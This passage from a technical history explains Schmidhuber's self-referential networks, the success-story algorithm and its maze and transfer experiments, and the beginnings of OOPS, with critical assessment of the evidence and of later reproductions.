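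Only gradient descent could change the slow network's own weights. A third network could have been added to change them, but then only gradient descent could have changed the third network's weights, and so on for each added network, as in the hierarchy of meta-evolution. Schmidhuber dealt with this as he had in 1987, by collapsing the levels into one.

### A network with access to all its weights

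From 1992 Schmidhuber worked on a recurrent network that could change its own weights while it ran. He published the design in three conference papers in 1993, of which *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* is the most detailed. He added special units to an otherwise ordinary network so that it could observe its errors, read its weights and rewrite them.

For each ordinary output, an extra input unit carries the error from the previous time step, which is the target minus the actual output. Without these inputs, the network could still change its weights, but it couldn't base the changes on its errors.

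Every connection also has a binary address. To read a weight, the network produces its address on a group of "analysing" units, and the weight's value arrives at an input called *val* one step later. To change a weight, the network produces its address on a group of "modifying" units and the size of the change on another output, Δ. If connection 101 has a weight of 0.4, and the modifying units produce 1, 0 and 1 while Δ is −0.3, the weight becomes 0.1.

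The units actually produce real numbers, such as 0.98 in place of 1, so the design needs a way to decide which connection a pattern refers to. It measures the squared distance between the pattern and each address, then applies a function *g* that is close to 1 when the distance is near zero and close to 0 otherwise:

*val*(*t* + 1) = Σ *g*(‖*ana*(*t*) − *adr*(*w*)‖²) · *w*(*t*), summed over all the weights

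*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) + Δ(*t*) · *g*(‖*mod*(*t*) − *adr*(*w*)‖²), for every weight

Here *ana* and *mod* are the patterns on the analysing and modifying units, and *adr*(*w*) is the address of the weight *w*. Each operation acts on every weight but has almost no effect on those with distant addresses. Because *g* is smooth, gradient descent can calculate how a slightly different address would have affected the result.

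Binary addresses also reduce the number of output units the network needs. With a separate output unit for each weight, the network could never have enough units, because each new unit would add several new connections. But *k* binary units can produce 2^*k* patterns, so *n* weights need only about log₂ *n* units. For example, a network with 10 input units and 30 others, in which every unit connects to each of the 30, has 40 × 30 = 1,200 connections. Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, 11 units are enough to address any of them. The 11 analysing units, the 11 modifying units and Δ use 23 of the 30 units, leaving seven for ordinary outputs and hidden units. A million connections would need only 20 address units in each group.

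The 1,200 connections include those that lead to the modifying units. By changing these, the network changes how it chooses later weight changes, including later changes to these same connections. Schmidhuber argued that, with enough hidden units and enough processing steps between inputs, such a network could run any weight-changing algorithm that an ordinary computer with limited time and memory could run. He reasoned that recurrent networks can imitate the logical operations that computers are built from. This argument establishes that suitable weights exist but doesn't show how to find them.

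Gradient descent trains only the network's *initial* weights. The network starts each training sequence with these weights and then changes them itself, and its current weights determine each change. At the end, the training procedure adds up the squared errors from the whole sequence and calculates how each initial weight contributed to the total. It adjusts the initial weights slightly, discards the final ones, and starts again. A sequence may consist of several tasks in a row, so initial weights that help the network learn later tasks from earlier ones tend to reduce the total error.

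The calculation requires a lot of computation because an initial weight can influence the later value of every other weight. The procedure therefore tracks *n*² effects, each of which may involve all the bits of an address, so the work per time step grows in proportion to *n*² log *n*. With 1,200 connections, it stores 1.44 million numbers and performs about 16 million operations per step. With a million connections, it would have to store a trillion numbers. The introductions to the other two papers give a much lower growth rate, *n* log *n*, but the derivations in both lead to *n*² log *n*.

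The network can change all of its weights, but not its wiring, the addressing scheme, the measure of its errors or the gradient descent that sets its initial weights. "There is no way of making everything adaptive," Schmidhuber wrote, since something has to favour the algorithms that lead to good results. Nothing checks a self-modification when the network makes it. If the change is harmful, the errors increase, and gradient descent makes similar changes less likely in later sequences.

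### A construction without an experiment

The 1993 papers gave a complete design for a self-referential network, an argument about what it could compute in principle, and an exact gradient for training it. They reported no experiments. Schmidhuber calls the work a thought experiment in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* and leaves experiments for the future in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm*. The papers therefore provide no evidence that gradient descent would find a useful learning algorithm for such a network, let alone one that improved itself.

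Even good performance on a task wouldn't have settled this. A network that always sets Δ to zero is an ordinary recurrent network, and it can adapt to a task by storing information in the activity of its units. Showing that self-modification helps requires a comparison with the same network when it can't change its own weights.

A small reproduction, cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, illustrates the problem. This unsigned entry in an online catalogue of experiments based on Schmidhuber's papers trains a recurrent network with six hidden units on the logic functions AND, OR, XOR and NAND. In each episode, the network receives all four possible input pairs with the correct answers for one function, then has to give the answers itself when the same pairs return. After 3,000 episodes, which take about five seconds on a laptop, overall accuracy ranged from 95% to 100% across eight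 runs from different random starting points. The lowest accuracy on any one function was 82%, on OR.

Unlike the 1993 network, this design adds a grid of fast weights, reset at the start of every episode, to a set of slow weights that the network can't change as it runs. It also can't change the weights that decide where and what to write, so it can't alter its own way of making changes. During the demonstrations it receives the correct answers as inputs, whereas the 1993 network receives errors.

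cybertronai maintains that the fast weights are the only place where the network can store which function it has seen. That isn't right, because the activity of the hidden units also carries over from one step to the next, and telling four functions apart takes only two bits of memory. The fast weights do form different patterns for different functions, and most of the writing happens during the demonstrations, so the network probably uses them. A run without writing would show whether it needs them, but the entry reports none. It also tests the network only on the four functions used in training, whereas Bengio and his colleagues had tried their rule on new ones. (The entry attributes a toy experiment to the original paper as well, which did not contain one.)

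Schmidhuber expected his method to have many local minima, meaning sets of weights that no small adjustment improves even though much better sets exist. This is a particular danger when a small change to one weight can make the network modify a different connection and alter everything that follows. In 1993 he worked on a variant in which the network changed its weights through outer products, which he described as requiring less computation to train and being less prone to local minima.

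Schmidhuber considered the reliance on fixed training sequences a major fault. The procedure discards the final weights after each sequence, so any improvement the network has made to its own learning is lost unless gradient descent happens to build something similar into the initial weights. He suggested testing the final weights against the best set so far and keeping whichever did better. This would let self-modifications accumulate but still require sequences for comparing the two sets. He said he would prefer a system that learned from a single continuous stream of experience and decided for itself how to divide it up.

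## The success-story algorithm for a learner that rewrites itself (1994–1997)

Schmidhuber described such a system in November 1994, in the first version of *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*. That September he had tried a simpler method, which searched for programs and slightly raised the probability of instructions that appeared in successful ones. Its results were good, and at first glance better than those in the report, but he had no principled way to decide how to adjust the probabilities. In the new system, the learner's own programs adjust the probabilities, and a short fixed procedure undoes the changes unless reward comes in faster afterwards.

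### One life without resets

In a typical reinforcement learning experiment, the experimenter runs many trials, for example by returning a robot to the entrance of a maze each time, and the learning algorithm treats each attempt as another sample from the same situation. Schmidhuber's learner has a single "life", from time 0 to a time *T* that it need not know in advance. Its memory carries over throughout, so its hundredth attempt at a maze starts from different memory contents than its first. Its only task is to collect as much reward as possible before *T*, though the user may see a series of tasks.

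The time the system spends learning also counts. In the 1994 experiments, each draw from a set of probabilities counted as one time step, as did saving or restoring a set, and nothing else counted. (Schmidhuber had tried measuring processor time directly but found it unreliable.) If a change to the policy takes 10,000 steps to compute, those steps lower the average reward by which the system later judges the change. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), which revived the design for agents in mazes, counted one step per action and none for computation. This made comparison with standard methods easier but removed the penalty for learning slowly.

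### A program made of probabilities

The system's memory consists of work cells and program cells. Work cells hold integers, such as sensor readings and intermediate results. Program cells hold probabilities for choosing instructions. Each time the system reaches a program cell, it draws an instruction at random according to the cell's current probabilities, draws the instruction's arguments from the cells that follow, and executes the instruction. It then moves on to the next cell, unless the instruction was a jump. An invalid instruction sends it back to the first cell.

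The instructions resemble assembler, a low-level language close to what a processor executes. For example, they add and copy numbers, or compare two numbers and jump depending on the result. The user adds a few more for the task, such as "one step north". Together, the instructions form a programming language that is universal except for the limits of finite memory. At first, all possible contents of a cell are equally likely, so the system behaves randomly.

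Two instructions, IncP and DecP, change the probabilities. IncP takes a cell, one of its possible contents and a factor, and multiplies the gap between that content's probability and 1 by the factor. Suppose a cell has 19 possible contents, each with a probability of 1/19, or about 0.053. With a factor of 0.5, IncP halves the gap from 0.947 to 0.474, so the chosen content's probability rises to 0.526 and each of the others falls to 0.026. DecP with the same factor would then halve 0.526 to 0.263 and scale the others up to 0.041. A third instruction, GetP, copies a probability into a work cell so that the system can calculate with it.

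IncP and DecP sit in program cells like any other instruction, so a sequence that contains them can be a learning algorithm, and the design has no separate level for learning or for learning to learn. In one of Schmidhuber's mazes, for instance, an input cell contained a 1 whenever the agent was at the goal. A sequence could check that cell and, if it found a 1, raise the probability of "one step east" in program cell 20. Another sequence could use IncP to make the first one run more often, or to make it change cell 30 instead.

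The cells' probabilities are the system's policy. Because they also determine how the policy changes, it is a self-modifying policy, a term that *Goedel Machines* applies to any policy that contains modifiable parts of the learning algorithm. No probability may fall below a floor, set at 0.001 in the experiments. The system can therefore become nearly but never fully deterministic, and every sequence of instructions remains possible.

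### Choosing when the test begins

Some changes help only after a delay, and some help only in combination. Suppose an agent has to open a door and then walk through it. Opening doors more often wastes time if the agent rarely walks forward, and walking forward more often makes it run into closed doors. A procedure that tested each change separately would reject both.

The instruction EndSelfMod lets the system group changes. The first IncP or DecP opens a self-modification program, which then includes everything the system does until it executes EndSelfMod. The procedure that undoes changes does nothing while the program is open. In the 1994 version, it ran after every instruction once the program had ended. If no reward had arrived by then, the program's reward rate was zero, and the procedure undid its changes at once. The changes could therefore last only if the program stayed open until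 some reward arrived.

This freedom could also let harmful changes escape a test. A self-modification program might lower the probability of EndSelfMod in every cell and so keep itself open. The floor limits the damage because, even at a probability of 0.001 per cell, the system still executes EndSelfMod about once in 1,000 instructions, and the test then counts the whole delay.

In a later version, EndSelfMod takes a number as its argument and blocks further changes to the policy until that many more non-zero rewards have arrived. The test takes place only after that, so the policy stays the same while the system gathers evidence. In the one experiment described in detail with this version, the system could choose when to stop making changes, but the experimenters fixed the wait at five rewards.

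### The stack and the success-story criterion

Schmidhuber first called the whole design incremental self-improvement. *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1999) built on the 1994 report and on a June 1995 note that introduced another name, environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA). The name that lasted, the success-story algorithm, refers only to the procedure that undoes changes.

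Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering explained in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997) that this procedure can work with any method of making changes. A single action may be a complete learning algorithm, such as a neural network's training procedure or adaptive Levin search (an ordered search through programs). In that case, the success-story algorithm filters the results of a fixed learning rule. Recursive self-improvement requires the policy itself to make the changes and to be able to alter how it makes them.

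The algorithm uses a stack, a list from which the latest entry always comes off first. Before each change to a program cell, the system puts a copy of the cell's old probabilities on the stack. The stack also contains tags, each of which records a time and the total reward up to that time. In the 1997 version, a test has four steps:

1. Find the latest tag and the one before it. If there is only one tag, use the start of life (time 0, reward 0) as the earlier one. If there are none, add a tag for the present and stop.
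2. Calculate the average reward per time step since each of the two.
3. If the rate since the later tag is higher, keep all the changes, add a tag for the present and stop.
4. Otherwise, take the saved probabilities above the later tag off the stack one at a time and put them back in their cells. Remove the tag and return to step 1.

Suppose there are tags at time 100, when the total reward was 10, and at time 200, when it was 30. The system changed its policy once after each tag. At time 300 the total reward is 38.

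| Period | Reward | Steps | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since time 200 | 38 − 30 = 8 | 100 | 0.08 |
| Since time 100 | 38 − 10 = 28 | 200 | 0.14 |
| Whole life | 38 | 300 | 0.127 |

The rate since time 200 is below the rate since time 100, so the algorithm undoes the later change and removes its tag. The rate since time 100 is 0.14, which is above the lifetime rate of 0.127, so the algorithm keeps the earlier change and adds a new tag at time 300.

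After each test, the surviving tags satisfy what Schmidhuber and colleagues call the success-story criterion:

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ᵥ))/(*t* − *t*ᵥ)

Here *t* is the current time, *R*(*t*) is the total reward so far, and *t*₁ to *t*ᵥ are the times of the surviving tags, oldest first, excluding the one the algorithm has just added. In words, reward has come in faster since each tag than since the tag before it.

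The reward rate since a tag exceeds the rate since the previous tag exactly when it exceeds the rate between the two. In the example, the system earned 20 units of reward between times 100 and 200, or 0.2 per step. The later change therefore needed more than 20 units in the next 100 steps to pass, but the system earned only 8. This equivalence also explains why the algorithm can stop as soon as the latest tag passes. Every older tag passed the same test when the next one went on the stack, so if the latest tag passes, the older ones still pass too.

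The reward since a tag includes the effects of all later changes. Suppose the change after time 100 brings no reward itself, but makes the system more likely to find a change that does. When it finds one, the reward rates measured since each change both rise, and both changes can stay. Edmonds scored his evolving operators on the programs they had just produced, which would give a change like this no credit. The 1987 design with a single pool of programs could not give such credit either, and Schmidhuber addressed this problem with the success-story algorithm.

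The stack needs little storage as long as few changes survive, because it holds only the old contents of the cells that those changes affected. Schmidhuber suggested overwriting the oldest entries if the stack filled up. The algorithm could then no longer undo the oldest changes, although the system could still reverse them with new changes.

### What the guarantee covers

The criterion holds after every test in any environment, even if rewards are random or the agent can observe only part of its surroundings, because the algorithm undoes changes that violate it, if necessary until no changes are left. The guarantee therefore covers only the reward already observed. Until the next test, the algorithm relies on the assumption that the surviving changes will remain useful, and the only evidence for each change is the average reward since it was made.

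Schmidhuber accepts this, but replies that inductive inference always relies on past experience without proof. He adds that if the universe punished someone tomorrow for scratching an ear ten years ago, the victim would generally have no chance of discovering why. He also concedes that experience is no guide to the future in most conceivable environments, but says no other learning method would help there either.

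A system that never changes its policy also meets the criterion. Schmidhuber and colleagues point this out, and answer that the floor on the probabilities forces the system to keep trying changes. They argue that if the environment and the instructions allow changes that speed up reward in the long run, the system "cannot help getting better". This claim is too strong for a system with a limited life, because the floor guarantees new attempts but doesn't make a good one likely. The system could spend its whole life making changes and undoing them. In an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, no change can last long.

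### Lucky changes and changed tasks

A lucky reward can keep a useless change in place for a while. Suppose the system in the example had received 20 extra units of reward at time 250, unrelated to anything it had done. The total at time 300 would be 58, the rate since time 200 would be 0.28, and the rate since time 100 would be 0.24, so the later change would stay. If nothing else improved and reward continued at 0.08 per step, the rate since time 200 would fall to 0.2 by about time 367. It would then no longer exceed the rate since time 100, and the next test would undo the change.

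A useless change lasts longer if good ones follow it, because it shares in their reward, much as EURISKO's H59 shared the credit for other rules' discoveries. Schmidhuber doesn't consider this a catastrophe, because the later gains must have outweighed the harm for the change to survive, and the system can still reverse it with a further self-modification. Both points are fair, but the number of surviving changes still doesn't show how many were improvements. To find out what one change contributed, an experimenter would have to remove it and run the system again, which isn't possible when the learner has only a single life.

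Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, wrote that the method "automatically learns to extend self-evaluations until the collected reward statistics are reliable". However, the algorithm has no measure of reliability, because it compares two averages and doesn't account for how much the reward varies. A system may learn to wait longer before a test if changes that lengthen the wait happen to survive, but the criterion doesn't guarantee this.

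A bigger weakness is that the algorithm compares the present with the past, rather than with what would happen now without the change. Suppose a system gets a reward of 0.1 per step until time 100, when a good change raises this to 0.2. At time 1,100 the task changes, and the system now gets 0.05 per step with the change but would get 0.01 without it. By time 3,100 the total reward is 10 + 200 + 100 = 310, so the rate since time 100 and the lifetime rate are both exactly 0.1. A test at that point undoes the change, and the system's reward per step drops by four fifths. Conversely, if the reward for every action suddenly doubled, useless changes would look successful.

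Schmidhuber replied that a learner can't tell whether its reward has fallen because the task has changed or because of delayed effects of its own actions. Without prior knowledge, he argued, it has no better option than to return to what worked best overall. He expected the algorithm to undo changes, starting with the most recent, until the policy suited both tasks. It would undo all of them only if what the system had first learned was useless for the second task. As the example shows, this is too optimistic when the second task simply gives less reward.

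cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a small recent reimplementation with a different learning rule, ran into this problem. Its maze stays the same, but each new task moves the goal to another corner. Under the strict criterion, the first few attempts at each new task set off an avalanche that cleared the stack. The programmer had to exempt every change from testing until it had been in place for 200 steps. Schmidhuber also allowed for a teacher who would stop the algorithm from undoing changes known to be valuable. That would work, but it would bring back the human judge on whom EURISKO had depended.

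Undoing a change restores only the probabilities, not the environment or the notes the system has written to itself in its work cells. If a new policy has led a robot to drain its battery, restoring the old policy does not recharge the battery. Schmidhuber answers that the system may learn its own ways of repairing such damage, and that the algorithm will keep them if they increase the rate of reward.

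### Drift, speed and the fixed rule

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows how a series of accepted updates can make an agent worse when the test leaves something out. Suppose an agent accepts any update that lets it solve more tasks within a time limit. It can solve ten tasks at first, but all too slowly to count. Each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

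The success-story algorithm includes a version of this safeguard, because it judges the surviving changes over longer and longer periods. It can therefore detect a change whose harmful effects appear late, but only after they appear, by which time the damage to the environment may be permanent.

Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim any particular speed of improvement, which they say depends on the environment and the system's initial instructions. They note that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, is not guaranteed to converge in finite time either. This comparison is a little generous to their own method, because Q-learning provably finds the best policy given unlimited experience, if the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. The success-story algorithm works without that condition, but no theorem shows that it would ever find the best policy.

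A universal language also makes the search harder at first, since the system has to look for ways of learning as well as for solutions. Schmidhuber granted that a conventional method with suitable built-in knowledge would solve many simple tasks sooner. He thought the freedom to revise the search might outweigh this in the long run, and that users could shorten the delay by supplying more powerful instructions. Neither point includes an estimate of the delay.

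Finally, the guarantee depends on a rule that the system can't change. IncP and DecP affect only the probabilities in program cells, so the system can't edit the success-story algorithm, the stack, the floor, the instruction set or the source of reward. In the experiments it could read the height of the stack, and Schmidhuber planned to let it examine the entries. He presents the fixed rule as a strength because, in his view, earlier self-modifying systems, including EURISKO, either left too much unmodifiable or lacked a convincing way of assigning credit. Schmidhuber and colleagues add that the system has some influence over the rule, because it can learn when to trigger a test.

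*Goedel Machines* later proposed replacing observed reward with mathematical proof, on the grounds that the success-story algorithm doesn't necessarily favour the changes that are provably best. A system built on the 1994 design could also write its own stricter tests and reverse any change that failed them. But it could not stop the fixed rule from undoing a good change, as with the task that gave less reward.

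## What the self-modifying reinforcement learners achieved (1994–1998)

Schmidhuber tried the 1994 design on two small tasks, first with the self-modification instructions IncP and DecP switched off and then with them on. He meant the runs to illustrate how the system works, not to evaluate it statistically. In 1997 he, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering reported larger experiments. Some used learners that modified themselves, while in others the success-story algorithm only filtered the results of a fixed learning rule.

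### Writing numbers and crossing a maze

One task used 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29. Every 1,000 time steps, the system received a reward equal to the number of variables that contained their own number, and all the variables were then reset to zero. Variable 0 therefore held the correct value unless the system changed it. Only one of the 19 instructions could write to a variable, and the system had to discover which one.

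Each run lasted a billion steps, or about half a day on a workstation of the time. Without self-modification, the average reward was 1.41, mostly from variable 0. With self-modification, the average was 10.5 after 10 million steps and about 23.7 at the end. The system first got all 30 variables right after 287 million steps, but the minimum set on the probabilities kept it from doing so every time.

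The other task was a maze of 9 by 6 squares, seven of them blocked. The system could sense only whether each neighbouring square was blocked and whether it had reached the goal. Every arrival earned 100 units of reward and sent it back to the start. A trip took 12,637 steps on average without self-modification, and 79.7 by the end of the run with it. The fastest trip took 22 steps, while the shortest route has 14 moves. (The total reward printed for the control run implies trips of only about 1,270 steps. Schmidhuber gives the longer figure twice, so the total is probably ten times too large.)

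These differences are large, but the control could not learn. With IncP and DecP switched off, its probabilities never changed, so it stayed as random as it was at the start. The comparison therefore shows only that the full system learned, not that it learned to learn. A better control would have changed the probabilities at random, at a fixed rate, and let the success-story algorithm undo the bad changes. If the full system had beaten that control, the likely reason would have been its control over its own changes.

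### Signs of learning to learn

The stack provides more direct evidence because it shows which changes survived. At one point in the number-writing run, it held 167 changes. Five of them had altered the probability of IncP in program cell 14, and eight had altered that of EndSelfMod in various cells. Schmidhuber interpreted such entries as "learning how to learn", and they affected how the system made later changes.

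However, 13 out of 167 is fewer than expected by chance. Each change targets one of 19 possible contents, so if the targets had been random, about 18 of the changes would have concerned IncP or EndSelfMod. Schmidhuber gives these figures as examples, so the full count may be higher. He doesn't say whether the changes raised or lowered the probabilities, or whether later changes were better as a result.

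The system also modified itself less and less at first. It made 36,729 changes in the first million steps, 9,045 in the second million, and about 4,000 per million after 10 million steps. It may have learned that most changes wasted time. But the number would also have fallen if useful instructions had displaced IncP and DecP in the program cells.

Sudden bursts of progress struck Schmidhuber most. In the maze, the record for the fastest trip fell to 83 steps and stood for 5.28 million steps, far longer than the system had been running until then. The system then broke the record six times within about 2.5 million steps, lowering it to 32. In another run, with unreliable inputs, the record barely moved for 533 million steps, then fell 13 times in about 100 million, from 50 to 20. He compared these bursts to the history of science, in which a revolutionary discovery makes many smaller ones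 possible.

Both learning to learn and ordinary learning could produce such bursts. When an agent finds a better way around an obstacle, small improvements along the new route can shorten its trips further. A record is also the best of many trips, so it can fall several times in quick succession once the typical trip gets shorter. Testing copies of the system from before and after a burst on a new maze would have shown whether the later copy learned faster.

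### Levin search and its adaptive version

For some of the 1997 experiments, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a search method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search tries programs in an order that depends on their probability and running time. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its instructions.

The search proceeds in phases, each with twice the time budget of the last. Every program gets a share of the budget equal to its probability. With a budget of 64 steps, for example, a program with a probability of 1/4 can run for 16 steps, and one with a probability of 1/64 for a single step. If no program solves the problem, each can run for twice as long in the next phase. A program stuck in an infinite loop therefore can't hold up the search.

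Suppose a program with probability *p* solves the problem in *t* steps. It gets enough time once the budget reaches *t*/*p*. Since the budgets double, the whole search takes less than 4*t*/*p* steps. The factor 4/*p* does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant. But the constant can be enormous. In one of the mazes below, the solution had a probability of about 2.65 × 10⁻⁷, which makes 4/*p* about 15 million.

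Plain Levin search starts afresh on every problem. Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996) introduced an adaptive version that makes the instructions of each successful program more likely. It closes a fraction γ of the gap between each of those instructions' probability and 1, and scales down the alternatives. Suppose there are nine equally likely instructions, γ is 0.2, and the search finds a four-instruction solution. The probability of each instruction in the solution rises from 0.111 to 0.289, so the whole program becomes about 46 times as likely. A program that shares three of the four instructions becomes 14 times as likely, but one that shares none becomes less than half as likely.

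Adaptation can slow down the next search, so Schmidhuber and colleagues added the success-story algorithm to undo changes that didn't help. The system can change the probabilities that guide its search, but not the rule for adjusting them, so it does meta-learning with a fixed outer loop.

### A large maze and seven goals

Schmidhuber and colleagues first tested plain Levin search on a maze of 39 by 38 squares. The agent could detect only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was free. After 97 million steps, the search found a program for the shortest route, which is 127 steps long. The program makes the agent walk to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, six times in all. Random search and two versions of Q-learning with similarly limited information never reached the goal within a billion steps.

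The choice of instructions favoured program search. Most of them made the agent walk until some condition held and then turn, so one instruction could cover a long corridor. Another repeated a section of the program, and only Levin search could use it. A program with loops can count five openings, whereas Q-learning had to choose each action based on the agent's current view or its last five instructions. The maze also happened to have a solution only four instructions long. When Q-learning was given the agent's exact position, it solved the same maze in about 695,000 steps, while Levin search took 140 times as many. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that their methods offer little in simple mazes that standard methods can handle.

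The next experiment tested transfer. A maze of 23 by 23 squares had seven possible goals, each harder to reach than the one before. The learner started with the first four goals and got another after every ten rounds. In each round it had to find all the current goals in order. One version of the adaptive search reset its probabilities whenever a goal was added, and the other kept them. The table gives the number of steps each method needed in the first round with all seven goals.

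| | Without the success-story algorithm | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Levin search | 27,820,000 | – |
| Adaptive search with resets | 650,000 | 405,000 |
| Adaptive search without resets | 289,000 | 230,000 |

This is good evidence of transfer. Plain search spent 17.3 million steps on the seventh goal alone, while the version with resets started the round with no knowledge and found all seven goals in 405,000 steps. The 230,000 figure excludes 30 earlier rounds of practice, but all 40 rounds together took that version only 873,000 steps.

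Most of the gain came from the adaptation. The success-story algorithm made the search a further 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, partly by undoing changes that had become too specialised. For instance, after the learner found the fifth goal, its probabilities favoured that solution so strongly that the sixth became harder to find. As time passed without reward, the algorithm undid some of these changes.

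Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 values of γ on these same tasks and reported the best one for each method. They did not count the time spent on this tuning, although their approach is supposed to count all the time spent learning. With the success-story algorithm, the search found every goal at every value of γ, so the choice mattered less. Without it, the version that kept its probabilities failed at high values. Being less sensitive to γ is probably more useful than the extra speed.

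### Learners that also changed how they learned

The other experiments in the 1997 paper used fully self-modifying policies. In one, the learner received random numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and had to compute a function of them. The function was *x* + *y* at first. As the learner's reward rate improved, it changed to *x* + *y* − *z*, then to the second, fourth and eighth powers of that expression. After about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the eighth power almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would have needed 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many.

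The order of the tasks could explain most of this speed-up. Once a program computes *x* + *y* − *z*, each later function takes only one more instruction to multiply the result by itself. With seven instructions and seven possible values for each of the three arguments, a random draw produces the right combination once in 7⁴ = 2,401 attempts. The experiment needed a comparison with a fixed learning rule, such as adaptive Levin search, on the same sequence of tasks.

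This run contains the clearest sign that a learner changed how much it learned. The learner soon began to use its self-modifying instruction much more often, then used it much less near the end, when there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how far the system was learning to use this instruction. The increase may have reinforced itself, because a change that makes self-modification more likely leads to more such changes, and can survive if other changes bring in enough reward. The decrease may have occurred because the finished program jumped back to its first instruction after each calculation, so it rarely reached instructions outside that loop. About 200 of the roughly 500,000 changes survived.

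A larger experiment placed two agents in a world of 600 by 500 pixels. One had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then fetched a second key and opened a second door on the way to the goal. The agent that reached the goal received 5 units of reward and its partner 3. At first they succeeded about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. After a billion cycles, the average time had fallen by a factor of 60 across four simulations. Several variants of Q-learning failed on the task. The agents had considerable built-in help, because some of their instructions detected their own key, their door or the goal, or turned them relative to one of these.

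*Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1996) describes an experiment in which three agents chased each other. Each gained 1 for catching its prey and lost 1 when its predator caught it. All three agents' stacks kept growing, which Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute to improving strategies for pursuit and evasion. But the three rewards always add up to zero, so the agents' reward rates can't all have risen since the same moment. All the stacks can still grow if the agents do badly at different times. Matches between late and early versions of the agents would have tested skill better.

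*Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1998) was the next paper in the series, written for a conference on simulated animals, or "animats". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. According to *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, the agents again had special instructions for recognising objects that the user had specified in advance.

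### Later tests

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* provides the most thorough independent test of the original design. It compares a close copy of the 1994 learner with a deep recurrent Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network that has a memory, on ten easy and ten difficult mazes of 13 by 13 squares. On the easy mazes, the self-modifying learner ended at just over 30% of the best possible reward rate, and the Q-network at almost 70%. On the difficult mazes, they ended at about 2% and 40%, respectively. The self-modifying learner mostly learned to prefer one direction. It got stuck less often than the Q-network, but the difference was not statistically significant.

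The Q-network also used far more computation. Its runs on the difficult mazes took 40 to 50 days, while most runs of the self-modifying learners took 20 to 60 hours. The old design therefore collected about as much reward per hour of computing as the Q-network, or more. In 1994, Schmidhuber had wanted to measure learners in roughly this way. A hybrid, in which a self-modifying policy controlled when to use and train a Q-network, reached 40–50% on the difficult mazes.

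The paper also reports that the agents learned to learn, on the grounds that after an initial burst the number of surviving changes kept rising over their lives. This is weak evidence, because more of the recent changes will survive simply from having been tested fewer times. The paper gives this explanation for a sharp peak at the very end.

cybertronai's small version of the transfer experiment gives a more discouraging result. Over ten runs, the learner solved an average of 83% of its final attempts at each task with the success-story algorithm and 70% without it. A learner that started afresh on every task solved 100%. The algorithm limited the damage from earlier learning, but the learner would have done better to forget everything.

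cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026), the catalogue that contains this entry, nevertheless marks the 1997 result as reproduced. That is too generous for a maze of 5 by 5 squares with no Levin search. cybertronai's *Session Report* (2026) explains that AI coding agents built the catalogue's 58 entries in about 41 hours, mostly unattended, under the direction of Yad Konrad. The catalogue also includes two small tests of plain Levin search. In one, the search tried 770,000 programs and found one with five instructions that counts the 1s in its input, which then worked on all 200 test cases.

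### Why the work thinned out

In 1997 Schmidhuber and colleagues planned to combine the success-story algorithm with "a whole variety of well-known algorithms", but little more seems to have appeared after 1998. Schmidhuber's 1999 book chapter was older work that he had announced in July 1996. Zhao applied self-modifying policies to noisy environments in 2002. In 2011 Schmidhuber called the success-story algorithm "a very simple but general method waiting to be re-discovered", but did not say why others had neglected it.

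The experiments suggest some reasons. The learners needed hundreds of millions of steps for small problems, and standard methods were much faster when they worked at all. The learners' low-level instructions were also poorly suited to perception. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* points out that a policy would need a long sequence of them just to imitate one pass through a neural network. Schmidhuber's interests had also shifted by 2011, when he planned to end his talk on the algorithm with newer methods he called "mathematically optimal".

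## Optimal program search and the Gödel machine (2002–2015)

Adaptive Levin search favoured the instructions of each successful program over others that the next task might require. In 2002, Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* addressed this weakness with the first of his "mathematically optimal" methods, a search called OOPS that reuses old solutions without making new ones much harder to find. A year later he proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its future reward.

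### How OOPS divides its time

OOPS receives its tasks in a fixed order and looks for a single program that solves every task so far. Once it has a program for the first five tasks, for example, it spends half its time on extensions of this program, which it tests only on the sixth task, and half on completely new programs, which it tests on all six. When either search succeeds, OOPS freezes the new code. Later programs can't alter frozen code, but they can call it as a subroutine or edit a copy.

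OOPS doesn't need to test an extension of the old program on the first five tasks because it writes each program while running it. It adds an instruction only when the program reaches the end of its code and needs another one. The old program finishes the first five tasks without reaching that point, so instructions added later never run on them.

Within each half, OOPS limits each program's running time in proportion to its probability, as Levin search does. When a program has used up its time or causes an error, OOPS removes the last instruction, restores the memory to its earlier state, and tries another instruction in its place.

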